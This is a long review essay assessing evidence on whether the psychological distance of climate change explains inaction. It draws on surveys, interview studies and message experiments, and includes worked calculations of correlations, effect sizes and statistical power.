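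Evidence about geographic distance alone is less consistent. Tvinnereim, Lægreid and colleagues (2020), in *Climate change risk perceptions and the problem of scale*, define "spatial optimism" as seeing climate change as less threatening to oneself than to people in more distant places. They describe the earlier evidence for it as mixed and note that many studies failed to rule out other explanations, so they ran a survey experiment in nine countries.

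The polls and the comparisons are compatible, because many people think both that climate change has reached their country and that it will harm others more. These beliefs alone are not enough to support the claim that psychological distance explains inaction.

### What people say without prompting

Someone who thinks psychological distance explains climate inaction could object that poll respondents may tick "already happening" because they know it is the correct answer, even though climate change still feels remote to them. Interviews and free writing avoid this problem because people can choose whether to mention distance.

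People often think of climate change as distant. When 46 German and 46 Taiwanese students each wrote ten statements about climate change, they frequently mentioned distance, above all distance in space. Lee and Barnett (2020), in *‘Will polar bears melt?’*, analysed 820 questions that British children aged 10 to 12 wanted to put to experts. The children asked much more about impacts far away than about local ones, and wrote more tentatively about impacts in Britain. The evidence on distance in time was mixed, since many questions treated climate change as a current threat. In Australian workshops, people associated climate change most strongly with distant images, although local images stirred more emotion.

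Of the 22 Canadians interviewed for *Making the links*, 13 spoke of climate change as spatially distant and 8 placed it in the future, but 18 expressed concern. Only 22 of the 246 remarks that the researchers coded for attitudes were about spatial distance.

People also describe climate change as close at some points in a conversation and distant at others. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* reports interviews with 36 residents of North Frisia, a low-lying stretch of the German coast, who did this and sometimes combined the two views. Some deliberately distanced themselves from consequences they found overwhelming. For them, the sense of distance came from fear, so a message that made climate change feel closer might bring that fear back.

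Samples this small can't estimate how many people feel distant from climate change, and most of them come from rich countries. They do show that people talk about climate change in terms of distance. They also suggest why a single rating on a seven-point scale may miss this. A North Frisian who feels close to the next storm surge but far from the climate negotiations can't express both in one number.

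The World Risk Poll also offers some support for the objection. When Gallup asked people to name the greatest risk to their safety in daily life, the environment and climate change came behind road accidents, crime, personal health and the economy. But people who named another risk first may still think of climate change as near.

### Why it matters if most people already feel near

If people already see climate change as happening here and now, a campaign to make it feel closer can do little to change their view. Most answers to the statements in *Climate Change From a Distance* were at the near end of a five-point scale. The most common answer was 2, and each higher number was less common than the one before. A message could move someone who answered 2 at most one point closer. Ben Newell asks why anyone should keep reinforcing an idea that people already hold, and suggests persuading them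 instead that they can act and that acting will work.

The number of people who could still be persuaded that climate change is already having serious consequences depends on the country. By the Reuters Institute's figures, a campaign that convinced a quarter of those who don't yet say this would change the minds of 8 percent of Brazilians and about 16 percent of Indians. The advice to reduce distance could therefore be poor in Brazil and still worth testing in India.

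A narrow spread of answers also weakens correlations. Suppose that in a country where people differ widely in how distant climate change feels, distance and action correlate at r = -.40. In a second country, each extra point of distance goes with the same drop in action, but the answers are only half as spread out. If u is the ratio of the two spreads, here 0.5, the correlation in the second country is

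r₂ = ur / √(1 - r² + u²r²) = -.20 / √.88 ≈ -.21

When most people in a survey feel that climate change is near, perceived distance varies little between them, so other causes of action account for more of the differences in what they do. This weakens the correlation between distance and action, even if a given change in distance still goes with the same change in action. A defender of the distance explanation can therefore say that a weak correlation in such a population understates the effect distance would have elsewhere.

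A narrow spread in perceived distance can weaken its correlation with action, but if people barely differ in how distant they think climate change is, distance can't explain why some act and others don't. The spread also isn't narrow in every survey. For a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is √(p(1 - p)), where p is the share who say yes. It is only 0.14 for the Chinese poll on everyday life, where 98 percent said yes, but 0.50, the largest possible, for the eight-country question about dates, where 48 percent did. Researchers who attribute a weak correlation to a narrow spread should show that the spread was narrow in their own sample.

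### How distant people think others feel

Repeating the claim that people see climate change as distant might do some harm. Van Valkengoed told Grist that people may be less inclined to act if they hear that everyone else sees the problem as remote, and that the myth could help explain why people underestimate how much others care. Newell made a similar argument.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether people misjudge how distant others think climate change is. Existing studies have instead measured what people think about others' concern, beliefs or support for action. For a direct test, researchers would ask people when and where they expect the damage, then have them guess how others answered. To find out whether the distance explanation causes any error in those guesses, they would also have to show it to a randomly chosen group of participants and not to the rest.

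The largest survey is the 2025 World Risk Poll, which asked people how serious a threat "most people" in their country thought climate change was. In high-income countries, 49 percent considered it very serious, but only 20 percent thought that most others did. Lloyd's Register Foundation treats such gaps as misperception, which is only partly justified. In France, 49 percent see a very serious threat, which is just short of a majority. If everyone there knew this, nobody would say that most people see one, and the gap would be 49 points instead of the 35 that the poll found. The mistake is much clearer in Portugal, where 66 percent see a very serious threat and only 24 percent think most people do, and in Germany, where the figures are 63 and 29 percent.

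*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025) tested beliefs about others in 11 countries, and the effect of telling people the true level of public agreement on climate change. Telling them was largely ineffective, except for a slight rise in willingness to express an opinion in favour of climate action (estimated effect 0.05, 90 percent interval -0.02 to 0.11). Correcting people's mistakes about how distant climate change is may also have little effect.

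Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, describes surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. Respondents often underestimated how many others supported climate action but overestimated how much those others did. An honest campaign would have to correct both beliefs, and learning that others do less than they thought could even discourage people.

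## Correlations between perceived distance, concern and action

Even where most people think climate change has already begun, some feel farther from it than others. According to the distance explanation, people who feel farther from it should be less concerned and do less about it. Researchers who make this claim often cite *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (2012), an early British survey by Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon. The survey supports the claim about concern much better than the claim about action.

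### The British survey

Early in 2010, interviewers from the polling company Ipsos MORI questioned 1,822 people aged 15 and over in England, Scotland and Wales. They asked how concerned people were about climate change in general, about its effects on them personally and about its effects on society. Their only question about action was whether people were "prepared to greatly reduce" their energy use to help tackle climate change, which measured intention without checking actual energy use.

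Spence and colleagues then used six measures of distance to predict concern and readiness to save energy. Each figure in the table is the difference in concern or readiness, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more distance on that measure, holding the other five constant. A negative figure supports the distance explanation.

| Measure of distance | Concern | Readiness to save energy |
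|---|---|---|
| Doubt about climate change (four questions combined) | -.35 | -.18 |
| It is unlikely to have a big impact on people like me | -.30 | -.19 |
| It is unlikely to affect my local area | -.18 | -.10 |
| Britain will feel the effects late or never | -.12 | -.08 |
| It will mostly affect areas far away from here | .01 | .00 |
| It will mostly affect developing countries | .03 | .08 |

Together, the six measures accounted for 54 percent of the variation in concern but only 18 percent of the variation in readiness, which correspond to correlations of about .73 and .43. Some of the gap may be due to measurement, since readiness was measured with one question and concern with an average of three, which is less noisy. But even if half the variation in the readiness answers were noise, correcting for it would raise .43 only to about .61.

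The wording of the readiness question may also have strengthened the link between readiness and doubt. Someone who would turn down the heating to save money, but who thinks climate change is a hoax, would have to disagree.

People who thought climate change would mostly affect developing countries were slightly *more* ready to save energy, the opposite of what the distance explanation predicts. This link was very small, but it was exactly as strong as the link between expecting the effects soon and being ready to save energy. The survey therefore gives campaigners as much reason to tell people that poor countries will suffer most as to tell them that the effects will come soon.

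Spence and colleagues suggest that thinking about distant victims may help people act on their core beliefs, as construal level theory would predict. A simpler possibility is that people who agree with the statement know more about climate change or care more about global injustice. Agreement was also almost unrelated to whether people expected a big impact on people like themselves (r = -.01), so agreeing with the statement doesn't mean feeling far from the problem.

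The statement that mentions distance most directly, about areas "far away from here", predicted neither concern nor readiness. The word "mostly" may partly explain this, as in other surveys. The measures that most resembled the questions about concern predicted concern best. Someone who expects climate change to have a big impact on people like them is very likely to report concern about its effects on them personally. The measure of doubt included a question about whether people exaggerate the seriousness of climate change, and few who think so will call themselves very concerned. The 54 percent therefore partly reflects people giving similar answers to similar questions. Spence and colleagues acknowledged that the measures might overlap, since people who expect larger impacts are more likely to expect some of them nearby.

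Concern also accounted for most of the link between distance and readiness. When the researchers combined the distance questions into one scale, each extra point of distance went with 0.57 points less readiness. After they added concern to the model, the figure fell to 0.14. They interpreted this to mean that distance reduces readiness by lowering concern.

But the same numbers could appear if concern came first. Someone who already worries about climate change may notice more news about nearby floods, which makes the problem feel closer, and may also turn down the heating. If many people were like this, comparing only people with equal concern would shrink the link between distance and readiness to act in the same way, but making climate change feel closer would not save any energy.

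Spence and colleagues warned that a survey taken at one point in time cannot establish cause and effect, but they wrote in the published abstract that their findings "clearly point to the utility of risk communication techniques designed to reduce psychological distance". The numbers don't justify the word "clearly", at least for messages meant to change behaviour.

### From intentions to everyday habits

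Volland's 2018 working paper, *Après nous le déluge?*, used a larger sample of 9,224 people from the 2008 round of a British household survey. They reported how often they did eight things, such as switching off lights in empty rooms, putting on more clothes instead of turning up the heating, and avoiding products with too much packaging.

In the same survey, about 82 percent of respondents expected climate change to affect people in the UK within 30 years, and another 11 percent expected it to do so within 200 years. The remaining 7 percent expected effects later or never.

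Volland compared people who expected climate change to affect the UK in 30 to 200 years with people who expected effects sooner. The second group reported saving more energy, by 0.10 to 0.14 standard deviations, and avoiding more waste, by 0.16 to 0.23, depending on which other characteristics Volland controlled for. This fits the distance explanation, and outright disbelief can't explain the difference because both groups thought climate change would affect the UK.

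The link is weak, though. Nearly nine in ten people in the two groups expected effects within 30 years, so gaps of this size correspond to correlations of only about .03 to .07. If opinion were evenly split, the same gaps would give correlations of about .05 to .11.

Volland also looked at distance in space, using questions about whether climate change was likely to cause long-lasting floods or severe food shortages in the UK and in other parts of the world. People who expected such damage in the UK reported doing more than people who expected it only abroad. When Volland included time and place in the same model, people who expected damage only abroad no longer differed reliably from people who expected none.

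This appears to conflict with the finding about developing countries. Volland suggests that because earlier surveys didn't name specific consequences, people may have imagined worse damage in more distant places. Someone who agrees that climate change will "mostly affect developing countries" might be thinking of catastrophe there, which is a reason to act. The questions about floods and food shortages name the consequences, so respondents have less to imagine for themselves.

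The link between expected timing and effort was weaker among older people. At age 20, people who expected effects within 30 years reported over 0.2 standard deviations more effort than those who expected them later. At 90, the gap was about 0.02. Volland interprets this to mean that people respond to consequences they expect to live through.

If this is right, nearness does affect behaviour, but through self-interest rather than abstract thinking. Anyone who thinks people simply choose an expected date that excuses their habits would also have to explain why the young do this and the very old do not. But the survey compared people of different ages at one time, so the pattern could also come from differences between generations.

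People's expectations also seem to respond to events. Severe flooding hit parts of the UK in August 2008, and people interviewed after that month were more likely to expect climate change to cause floods there. Expectations of food shortages did not clearly change. A general shift in environmental attitudes would probably have affected both, so beliefs about distance seem to reflect more than people's general outlook.

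The behaviour data are self-reported, so people may exaggerate how often they switch off the lights, and the eight habits are not the ones that matter most for a person's carbon footprint. Volland acknowledges that respondents may adjust their expectations to justify what they already do, and suggests using the survey's repeated interviews to investigate. Researchers could check whether people change their habits after they come to expect earlier effects, or before.

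Volland describes two earlier studies of behaviour with different results. Pahl and colleagues (2005) found that 90 British students rated their own risk from 22 environmental hazards as lower than other people's, but that this was unrelated to how environmentally they behaved. With so few students, the study had about an even chance of detecting a correlation of .20. In a much larger Australian sample, Reser and colleagues (2012) found that people who believed climate change had already affected them were more likely to recycle or drive less.

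### Distance or doubt?

The three Australian studies in *Climate Change From a Distance* show how much the correlation depends on what else researchers measure. The first two, the 2014 and 2016 surveys, measured distance on two scales, and the figures below use the main one, which had 18 statements. The surveys also asked people how willing they were to sacrifice time, money, effort and social relationships for the environment, and which emissions policy they would vote for. The policies ranged from no cut at no cost to a 25 percent cut that would reduce national income by $1,200 per person.

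The table gives the simple correlations, then the figures after the researchers controlled for a dozen other factors, including scepticism about climate change, politics, age, income and how much people think about the future.

| Survey | Type of action | Simple correlation with distance | Link after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Personal sacrifices | -.50 | -.19 |
| 2014 | Emissions policy | -.53 | .02 |
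| 2016 | Personal sacrifices | -.30 | -.09 |
| 2016 | Emissions policy | -.41 | -.02 |

Greater perceived distance correlated fairly strongly with less action in all four cases. With the controls included, only the correlation with personal sacrifices in 2014 remained statistically significant.

Scepticism explains much of the drop. With a single control, the link between distance and action among equally sceptical people is

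β = (r_DA - r_DS × r_SA) / (1 - r_DS²)

where D is distance, A is action and S is scepticism. In the 2014 survey, distance correlated with scepticism at .79, and scepticism correlated with choosing a stronger policy at -.64. The formula gives

β = (-.53 - .79 × -.64) / (1 - .79²) = -.024 / .376 ≈ -.06

Controlling for scepticism alone therefore removes nearly all of the link with policy. The same calculation reduces the link with personal sacrifices from -.50 to about -.28, and adding the other controls reduces it further, to -.19.

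The main distance scale may not have measured distance, because it correlated as strongly with scepticism (.79) as with the other distance scale (.76). In 2016 the correlations were .74 and .69.

Some overlap is unavoidable because one of the four dimensions of distance is whether climate change will happen at all. But the items about time, place and people were also closely related to the items about likelihood, so removing the likelihood items would probably not solve the problem.

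Defenders of the distance explanation can object that these controls remove too much. If feeling far from climate change makes people more sceptical, then scepticism is part of how distance affects action, and controlling for it hides a real effect. The objection is sound in principle, and a survey taken at one time can't show how much of the drop from -.50 to -.19 comes from removing a false link and how much from removing part of a true one. But using the simple correlation as evidence for the distance explanation requires assuming that all of the link is real, which is harder to defend.

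Political outlook might influence both perceived distance and action, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries, and found that values, ideologies and worldviews predicted belief in climate change better than education, knowledge or experience of extreme weather did.

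Attention to the future may also help explain the link between perceived distance and willingness to act. In the 2014 survey, people who gave more thought to the future consequences of their actions felt closer to climate change (r = -.57 with distance) and were more willing to make sacrifices (r = .56). After controls, thinking about the future was the strongest predictor of personal sacrifices, with a coefficient of .37, about twice that for distance.

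The researchers also point out that cause and effect could be reversed, because people who are unwilling to make sacrifices may convince themselves that climate change is distant.

The two surveys also produced different results for the same people-based measure of action, personal sacrifices. Its correlation with distance weakened from -.50 to -.30, a larger change than chance would easily explain. In 2014 Australia was repealing its emissions trading scheme and climate policy was prominent in political debate, but by 2016 it no longer was. If political debate can strengthen the correlation this much, a figure from one country in one year is a poor guide to how distance affects action elsewhere.

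### An experiment that did not change distance

Both surveys also measured abstract thinking. In 2014, neither of two measures of it was related to how distant people felt from climate change. In 2016, the researchers added environmental items to the Behavior Identification Form, and people who gave more abstract answers felt *closer* to climate change (r = -.32).

The wording may partly explain this reversal. The abstract description of carpooling, for example, was "reducing the number of cars on the road", while the concrete one was "sharing transportation with others". An environmentalist might choose the first because it mentions an environmental benefit. But the ordinary items, such as greeting someone, also gave a reversed correlation (r = -.22), so the environmental wording can't be the whole explanation. *Climate Change From a Distance* describes distance and abstraction as unrelated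 in all three studies, which is true of only the first and third.

In the third study, the researchers tried to change distance and abstraction directly. They randomly assigned 319 students in Perth to one of seven groups. Six groups watched an animated map of rainfall declining across south-western Australia. The map was the same for all six, but its dates put the worst of the drought in 2014, 2050 or 2085. These students then answered questions about either *how* rainfall was changing, to encourage concrete thinking, or *why*, to encourage abstract thinking. The seventh group did not see the map.

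Each student also received ten one-dollar coins and could donate any of them to a charity that restores landscapes in Western Australia. At the end, the experimenters offered a choice of chocolates and secretly noted who took the Fairtrade one.

Students who saw the drought arrive in 2014 felt no closer to climate change than those who saw it arrive in 2085. Donations, chocolate choices and willingness to make sacrifices didn't differ reliably between the groups either. If anything, students who saw the earliest drought tended to donate less, perhaps because they thought present-day Perth was coping.

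The videos failed the manipulation check, so the experiment is of little use for judging whether nearness leads to action. It does show that changing the date of a drought in a video by 71 years may not be enough to make climate change feel nearer.

Students who already felt farther from climate change did, however, report less willingness to make sacrifices (r = -.36) and donate less (r = -.22). The donation result is more impressive than its size suggests because it involves real money rather than another questionnaire answer. But distance accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in donations, and the researchers didn't control for scepticism, which also correlated with smaller donations (r = -.19).

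### Other correlations for comparison

The pooled correlation between distance and action, -.24, is hard to judge without comparing it with other influences on climate action. Among the Perth students, willingness to make sacrifices correlated at .41 with feeling able to do something about climate change and at .42 with thinking about the future, both slightly stronger than its correlation with distance.

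*Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023) combined 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, which included behaviour, intentions, policy support and seeking information. The average correlation was .18, a little weaker than the one for distance, but correlations differed greatly between kinds of hope. Hope about one's own ability to act correlated with engagement at .40, while hope based on the belief that climate change is not a problem correlated at -.40. The second kind is close to scepticism, and a questionnaire that mixed the two would produce a misleading average. Distance scales that include doubt about climate change have a similar problem.

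Living through a flood or drought brings climate change about as near as it can get, but such experience is only weakly correlated with people's views of climate change. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change perception* (Xia, Ye and colleagues, 2022) pooled 302 results from 70 articles, covering 351,378 people in 12 countries, and found a correlation of .098 (95 percent interval .061 to .135). Other statistical methods gave lower estimates, between about .05 and .06, and Xia and colleagues also found signs of publication bias.

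These views were mainly beliefs and concern, not action, so the figure isn't directly comparable with -.24. But the link would probably be stronger if people felt close to climate change mainly because they had encountered its effects. Correlations were also higher when people reported their own experience than when researchers studied actual victims. People who already worry about climate change may be more likely than sceptics to remember the same hot summer as an example of it.

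The research on hope also includes experiments, so the correlation found in surveys can be compared with the effect of trying to increase hope. Messages and activities meant to increase hope raised engagement by an average of d = 0.08, equivalent to a correlation of about .04. That is less than a quarter of the .18 correlation between hope and engagement in surveys.

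## Experiments with messages that bring climate change closer

Keller and colleagues reviewed 51 experiments on the psychological distance of climate change, 45 of them with Western participants. Most compared a message that presented climate change as near with one that presented it as distant, but the two messages often differed in other ways too.

### Three ways to change distance

Researchers most commonly tell one group about nearby effects of climate change and another about faraway ones, usually through a news report or similar text and sometimes through videos, photographs or maps. This method resembles real campaigning, since anyone who writes about a flood has to say where it happened.

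Comparing messages about different disasters makes it hard to isolate the effect of distance. Suppose half of a group of people in Bristol read about a flood in Bristol, and the other half read about a drought in Kenya. If those who read about the flood support a carbon tax more strongly, the reason could be that the flood is nearer, that floods frighten people more than droughts do, or that readers can picture streets they know. The comparison could also hide a real effect of distance. If the drought kills thousands of people and the flood causes minor damage, the drought's severity could cancel out the effect of the flood's nearness.

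*Taking climate change here and now* (Chu and Yang, 2018) reports an experiment with more than a thousand Americans. Liberals and conservatives disagreed less about climate change after seeing a nearby, familiar example than after seeing a distant, novel one. Because the examples differed in both distance and familiarity, the comparison can't separate their effects. Social distance is also hard to isolate. In *Perceived similarity to a climate victim increases the likelihood of donation*, Miniard and colleagues varied the race and income of a climate victim in a short story, but race and income also affect how much people think a victim needs or deserves help.

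Researchers don't agree on what counts as near or far, either. The nearby place may be the reader's own community or their whole country, and the faraway one is sometimes the entire world, which includes the reader's home. "The distant future" has meant ten years, thirty years and the end of the century. Many experiments also change several kinds of distance at once. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans’ Climate Change Preferences* (2025), a working paper, separates them with a conjoint experiment, in which researchers combine features at random and estimate how much each one matters. The 700 Republican participants saw descriptions of disasters that varied separately on all four kinds of distance.

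A second method keeps the event the same and changes how far away it feels. In the timeline task, people mark a year on a line. On a line from 2014 to 2085, the year 2020 is less than a tenth of the way along and looks close. On a line from 2014 to 2025, it is past the middle and looks far off. Bashir and colleagues (2014) found that the longer line also made Canadian students more willing to act, but one sample had only 65 people, spread over five groups, and the other had only 182. Soliman and colleagues (2018) used the same task with 147 students and found no overall difference in intentions.

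The map task similarly varies distance in space. In *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?*, Schuldt, Rickard and Yang (2018) asked Americans to scroll across a computer map from the United States to the Maldives, a low-lying island nation. Some had a zoomed-in map and had to scroll much further than those with a zoomed-out one. Both groups scrolled to the same islands, threatened by the same rising sea, so differences in the severity of the disaster couldn't explain the results. But making the Maldives feel closer doesn't necessarily make climate change feel closer, because an American could still regard the flooding there as someone else's problem.

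The third method varies how near a policy is in time or place. Researchers might ask one group about a ban on petrol cars from 2030 and another about a ban from 2050. The later ban delays the benefits, but it also delays the cost and gives drivers time to replace their cars. Varying the place raises the same difficulty, because a flood barrier in one's own town brings both protection and roadworks.

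Sparkman and colleagues (2021) asked 3,587 people in Japan to choose between policies and found less support for those with distant benefits. An ordinary preference for benefits people will live to enjoy would explain that. In an American experiment by Singh (2016), people who already felt close to climate change supported policies whether they started now or later, while people who felt far from it supported only the later ones. Results like these can help a government choose a start date, but they provide little evidence on whether making climate change feel nearer would win over the second group.

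### Successes, null results and backfires

Jones, Hine and Marks (2017) report one of the clearest successes in *The Future is Now*. They showed 333 Australians a video that presented climate change as either near or far on all four dimensions of psychological distance. People who saw the near version were more concerned and had stronger intentions to help limit climate change.

The researchers then used a path analysis, which estimates the routes by which one thing affects another. The video's effect was explained entirely by two kinds of distance: how uncertain the effects of climate change seemed, and how similar the people affected seemed to the viewer. Distance in time and place, which most campaign advice emphasises, didn't explain the effect. The result supports telling Australians that climate change is certain and will affect people like them, more than it supports telling them that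 it is local and happening now.

The role of uncertainty also allows a simpler explanation. Distance scales overlap heavily with scepticism, so the near video may have worked by convincing people that climate change is real. Jones and colleagues also had no control group that saw neither video, so the far video might have lowered intentions while the near one had no effect. A campaigner therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a near message works better than no message.

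By contrast, Schuldt and colleagues' map task did not increase support for climate policy in either of two experiments, with 240 and 251 Americans. People who scrolled a shorter distance across the map judged the Maldives to be closer. In the second experiment, they also described the islands' problems in more concrete language, as construal level theory predicts.

Yang and colleagues (2020) repeated the map task with two samples of 175 and 226 Singaporean students. The Maldives again felt closer after the short scroll, but this time the students' language was no more concrete. In the first sample, the short scroll raised policy support among liberals. In the second, liberals were more supportive whichever map they had used.

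Several American experiments offer some support for proximising. According to Keller and colleagues, conservatives tended to support climate policy less than others did after reading about distant effects, but politics mattered less after people read about near ones. If that pattern were reliable, near messages could be useful for conservative audiences even if they made no difference on average. In the Singaporean study, however, the nearer map helped only among liberals. In an experiment by Rickard and colleagues (2016), American conservatives were most supportive when the effects were near in space but far in time.

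The 2016 experiments by Brügger and colleagues support a different defence of the theory, that nearness changes people's reasons for acting but not how much they do. The researchers gave 80 British students, and then 330 British residents, texts about either local or global effects. Policy support and intentions did not differ between the two texts, but in making these judgements, people relied more on fear after the local text and more on their scepticism about climate change after the global one.

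In the second experiment, the researchers also tried to raise or lower participants' fear. If nearness strengthens the effect of fear, people made more fearful should have responded most strongly to the local text, but they didn't. The pattern appeared only for self-reported fear. People who report a lot of fear about climate change probably differ from others in many ways, such as having read more about it, and any of these differences could produce the pattern.

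A message meant to make climate change feel closer backfired in an experiment with 2,201 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area (Mildenberger, Lubell and Hummel, 2019). *Top-down maps of sea-level rise can undermine public concern*, a policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, reports that people who saw a map of projected flooding in their own zip code, for example after a one-metre rise, became less concerned about sea-level rise than people who saw no map. The drop was concentrated among those who accept climate science. It was smaller in zip codes that face extreme flooding, but concern still fell for many people in places where the map showed some flooding.

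The maps reduced people's concern but not their willingness to pay for adaptation. But Keller and colleagues report that in another Californian experiment, by Halperin and Walton (2018), a message presenting climate change as near was associated with weaker climate action or policy support.

Maps of this kind show nearby places in the distant future. The same research group then studied coastal residents across the United States, including people whose own property is likely to flood this century. Mildenberger, Marlon and colleagues report in *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities* that distant-future projections again lowered concern, even among residents who face flooding. But telling residents how sea-level rise would affect their daily commute raised their concern. Both messages were local, so being local can't explain why their effects differed. Palm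 and Bolsen report in *‘Sea-level rise won’t affect my house’* that flood maps also failed to sway coastal residents in Florida.

### How much closer people felt

Only 23 of the 51 experiments that Keller and colleagues reviewed included a manipulation check, which measured felt distance or abstract thinking. The manipulation changed everything it was meant to change in 13 of the 23, part of it in seven, and nothing in three. In nine of the other 28, the distance was part of a policy or a survey question, so there was less need for a check. Most of the rest showed people near or far effects but did not measure whether climate change then felt nearer.

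Even when messages changed how distant climate change felt, the change was often small. The largest changes came from two British experiments. Loy and Spence (2020) gave 508 people texts about near or far effects of climate change, and Wharton (2020) gave 152 people texts and images. By contrast, Chu and Yang's 2020 experiment with 1,282 Americans barely changed felt distance.

Keller and colleagues give some of these results as η², the share of the variation in felt distance that the message accounts for. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is

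d = 2√(η² / (1 - η²))

so the figure of .05 for social distance in the Australian video experiment is a d of about 0.46. In the table, a higher d means that the near message made people feel closer.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in felt distance (d) | Effect on action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and Yang (2020) | 1,282 Americans | 0.13 for place, 0.11 for people | No difference in policy support |
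| Brügger and colleagues, second experiment | 330 Britons | 0.20, not significant | No difference in policy support or intentions |
| Jones and colleagues | 333 Australians | 0.20 (time, not significant) to 0.46 (people) | Stronger intentions |
| Soliman and colleagues | 147 Canadian students | 0.36 | No overall difference in intentions |
| Schuldt and colleagues | 240 and 251 Americans | 0.45 and 0.33 | No difference in policy support |
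| Yang and colleagues | 175 and 226 Singaporean students | 0.43 and 0.35 | Depended on politics |
| Loy and Spence | 508 Britons | 0.87 for place, 0.47 for people | Indirect link only |
| Wharton | 152 Britons | 0.90 | Stronger intentions |

If nearness leads to action, the experiments that changed felt distance most should have had the most success. Wharton's fits that expectation. Loy and Spence's fits it less well because they found only an indirect connection. The far text made climate change feel farther away, and people who felt it was farther away did less. Loy and Spence randomly assigned the texts but not the feeling of distance, so the link between that feeling and what people did is only a correlation.

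The checks also measured different things, so their figures are less comparable than they look. Loy and Spence's questions were about climate change in general, while those in the map experiments were about the Maldives and those in the timeline experiments were about a particular year. A message can probably change how distant a single place or date seems more easily than it can change a belief about climate change that someone has held for years.

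Small changes in felt distance also make null results hard to interpret. Suppose the whole correlation of -.24 between distance and action were cause and effect. A message that brought climate change closer by 0.4 standard deviations would then raise action by

0.4 × 0.24 ≈ 0.10 standard deviations

An experiment would need more than 3,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. Schuldt and colleagues had 251, which gave them a chance of about 12 percent, so they would probably have found no effect even if the distance explanation were right. Loy and Spence had a better chance, about 65 percent, if we take their figure for place to represent distance as a whole.

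The same arithmetic is also a reason to doubt the successful experiments. In an ordinary comparison of 333 people, a difference must be at least 0.22 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the Australian video raised intentions by that much, its effect on felt distance can't explain the whole increase, and the video probably worked partly in other ways. Small experiments are therefore poor evidence either for or against the distance explanation.

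### More recent attempts

Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the problem of mismatched disasters in a registered report, *How Affinity With Places Affects the Indirect Experience of Climate Extreme Weather Events*. They gave British participants a news article about a flood in either Germany or Madagascar, with only the place changed between versions. A third group read a general article about climate change and flooding that mentioned no particular place. After exclusions, 972 people remained.

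Average support for 19 climate policies was 4.01 out of 5 among participants who read about the German flood, 4.05 among those who read about the Malagasy flood and 4.03 among those who read the general article. Participants could also promise part of a £50 prize to a climate organisation if they won it, and the three groups promised an average of £17.30, £17.50 and £17.50 respectively. For policy support, the 95 percent interval for the effect of the German article relative to the Malagasy one is about -0.22 to 0.08 standard deviations, which is consistent with at most a very small benefit. For donations, the interval is about -0.17 to 0.14 standard deviations.

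This is much stronger evidence than an ordinary null result from a few hundred people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of distance either. Participants rated Germany as closer, more familiar and more like home, but they thought Madagascar was much more vulnerable (d = 0.94) and cared slightly more about it (d = 0.21). Sympathy for a vulnerable country could have offset its distance. Any two real countries will differ in ways like this, even if the articles about them match word for word.

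The researchers also chose Germany over Britain as the near place because some participants would have experienced British floods themselves. The experiment therefore compared a fairly near country with a far one, a milder contrast than a campaign about the reader's own street would offer. It also measured how people felt about the two countries, not how distant climate change felt.

Location had some effect on emotions. Participants who had read about Germany used the strongest emotional language when summarising the article for a friend. They also reported a little more sadness and worry than people who had read the general article, but less hope and much less shame and embarrassment (1.65 compared with 2.38 on a five-point scale). The researchers describe the reaction to the German flood as stronger, but shame and embarrassment were clearly weaker. Readers might well feel more ashamed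 after reading about climate change in general than about a particular flood abroad.

In Texas, a message about a local disaster didn't make climate change feel closer. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* (2025) compared people who read about Hurricane Imelda, which hit the state in 2019, with people who read about Cyclone Idai, which hit Africa the same year. A third group read only the general passage that came before both stories. Among the 472 participants, felt distance, policy support and intentions didn't differ reliably between the groups. The rainfall videos in *Climate Change From a Distance* had also failed to make climate change feel closer.

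The researchers suggest that climate change already felt close to the Texans, so the message could not bring it much closer. Nearly 45 percent had been through a hurricane, and about three quarters scored at or below the midpoint of the distance scale. One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers excluded 305 of the 777 people who finished the survey, partly for poor summaries of the passage they had read. Excluding people because of how they responded to a message can make the remaining groups less comparable. Answers to the questions about intentions were also poorly correlated with one another, which would make a small effect harder to detect.

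The most encouraging recent result comes from Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), the team that later carried out the 2026 meta-analyses. *Going the distance* starts from the observation that near messages often fail to make climate change feel near. The team told 349 French students about either immediate or distant consequences, then asked some of them to relate those consequences to their own experience. Reading about immediate consequences made climate change feel closer only to students who also related them to their own experience. To the extent that these students felt closer to climate change, they also saw more risk, reacted more emotionally and became more willing to help limit it.

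This may explain why so many earlier messages had little effect: readers may not have connected a story about a nearby flood with anything that had happened to them. But a student who has just written about a heatwave in their own flat has not only reduced distance but also recalled a vivid memory and thought harder about the subject than someone who only read a text. They may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Felt closeness was again only correlated with willingness within the experiment.

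The second Texan experiment suggests that personal memories can work by making people worry. Its 414 participants either wrote about a time when climate change had made them anxious, read about a recent wildfire in Texas, or wrote about their evening routine. Writing about the anxious memory raised anxiety more than reading about the fire. More anxious participants supported climate policy more and did more of a dull number-checking task that earned money for an environmental group. The researchers concluded that evoking anxiety could be a better strategy than describing local effects. They didn't measure felt distance, so it's unknown whether the writing also made climate change feel closer.

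In *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026) varied whom climate change was said to affect and when. Neither change had a consistent effect on how distant climate change felt, so even recent experiments designed to reduce that distance have no reliable way of doing so.

### Why a near message might fail or backfire

Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*, pointed out that messages presenting climate change as close were not producing the expected gains, and argued that there were good psychological reasons for this. Researchers have since proposed several explanations but tested few of them directly.

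A local map may reassure people. Someone who lives on a hill in Oakland and sees flooding marked only along the shore learns that their own house will stay dry. The 2035 Initiative suggests a version of this explanation, that maps draw attention to private homes and away from the roads, public services and local economy that everyone depends on. Concern dropped less in the worst-affected zip codes, which fits this explanation. The result for commuting does too, since a flooded road can affect someone whose house is dry.

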